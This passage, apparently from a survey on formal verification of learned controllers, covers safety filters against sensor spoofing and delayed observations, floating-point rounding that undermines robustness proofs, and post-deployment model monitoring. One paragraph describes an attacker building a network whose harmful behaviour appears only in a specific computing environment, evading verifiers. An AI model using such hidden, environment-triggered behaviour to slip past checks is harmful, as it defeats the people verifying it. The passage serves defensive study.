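This approach works no matter how much a reading changes, but it requires sensors that the attacker can't reach and an accurate model of how the system moves. Tan and colleagues cover linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control inputs. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the guarantees to nonlinear systems, and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies the approach to flight control.

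An attacker might also delay correct readings instead of changing them. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes shields that receive an earlier state and the actions taken since, and allow only actions that are safe in every state the system could now be in. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports tests of such shields in CARLA, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections. The shields' guarantee covers delays up to a chosen maximum.

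### Rounding in deployed networks

Methods that bound a network's output usually treat its calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. With the 32-bit floating-point numbers that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions can vary between chips, and even between runs on the same chip when it does calculations in parallel.

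*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed in 2020 that floating-point error can void a proof. It presents an efficient search for images that fool a network even though a verifier has declared the network robust to them. The verifiers were "complete", meaning that they would always give the right answer with exact arithmetic.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a different danger, in which the attacker designs the network. The attacker can build in harmful behavior that appears only in a particular computing environment, so a verifier that examines the ideal version of the network misses it. The paper attributes this mainly to the order of operations rather than the size of rounding errors. Running the verifier with more precise numbers doesn't help unless the deployed network uses them too.

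For an ordinary trained network, rounding is probably a smaller concern than a wrong transition probability or a corrupted sensor. Rounding can't change the choice of action if the best action's certified lead over the others is larger than the largest possible rounding error. COOL-MC is also less exposed to rounding errors than methods that bound a network's output, because it runs the actual network in every state. However, the deployed system may act differently if it uses another chip and two actions have nearly equal scores.

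The 2020 paper recommends that verifiers account for the exact arithmetic of the deployed program, or that developers use quantized networks, whose simpler numbers avoid the problem. A developer who gets a network from someone else has more reason to take these precautions, since the supplier may have introduced rounding errors deliberately.

### Assumptions that can be checked

Supporters of formal methods can reply that experiments depend on assumptions too. An attack experiment in a simulator also leaves out real cameras and real traffic, and researchers often don't mention this. A proof requires explicit assumptions, which developers can then check. Cleaveland and colleagues, for example, write their assumption about the detector as an inequality, so other researchers can collect more images and test it.

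Developers can also keep checking after deployment. Calinescu and colleagues describe tools that update a model's probabilities with data from the running system and then repeat the verification. Suppose the railway's model gives a clear track a 0.1 probability of becoming occupied each minute. If this happens in 30 of the next 100 minutes, the 95% confidence interval is 0.21 to 0.40, which excludes 0.1, so the railway needs a new model. A shield that often gets stuck can also be a sign that the model needs replacing.

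This is a strong reply to the complaint that models contain guesses, but it has two limits. First, experiments on the deployed system don't need a model of it. When a human player beat a KataGo bot online, the result already reflected the bot's real hardware, rounding and search. Second, monitoring works best for gradual changes such as heavier traffic. A hostile driver can behave like ordinary traffic for months and then enter the track once, and no measurement would contradict the model until the collision.
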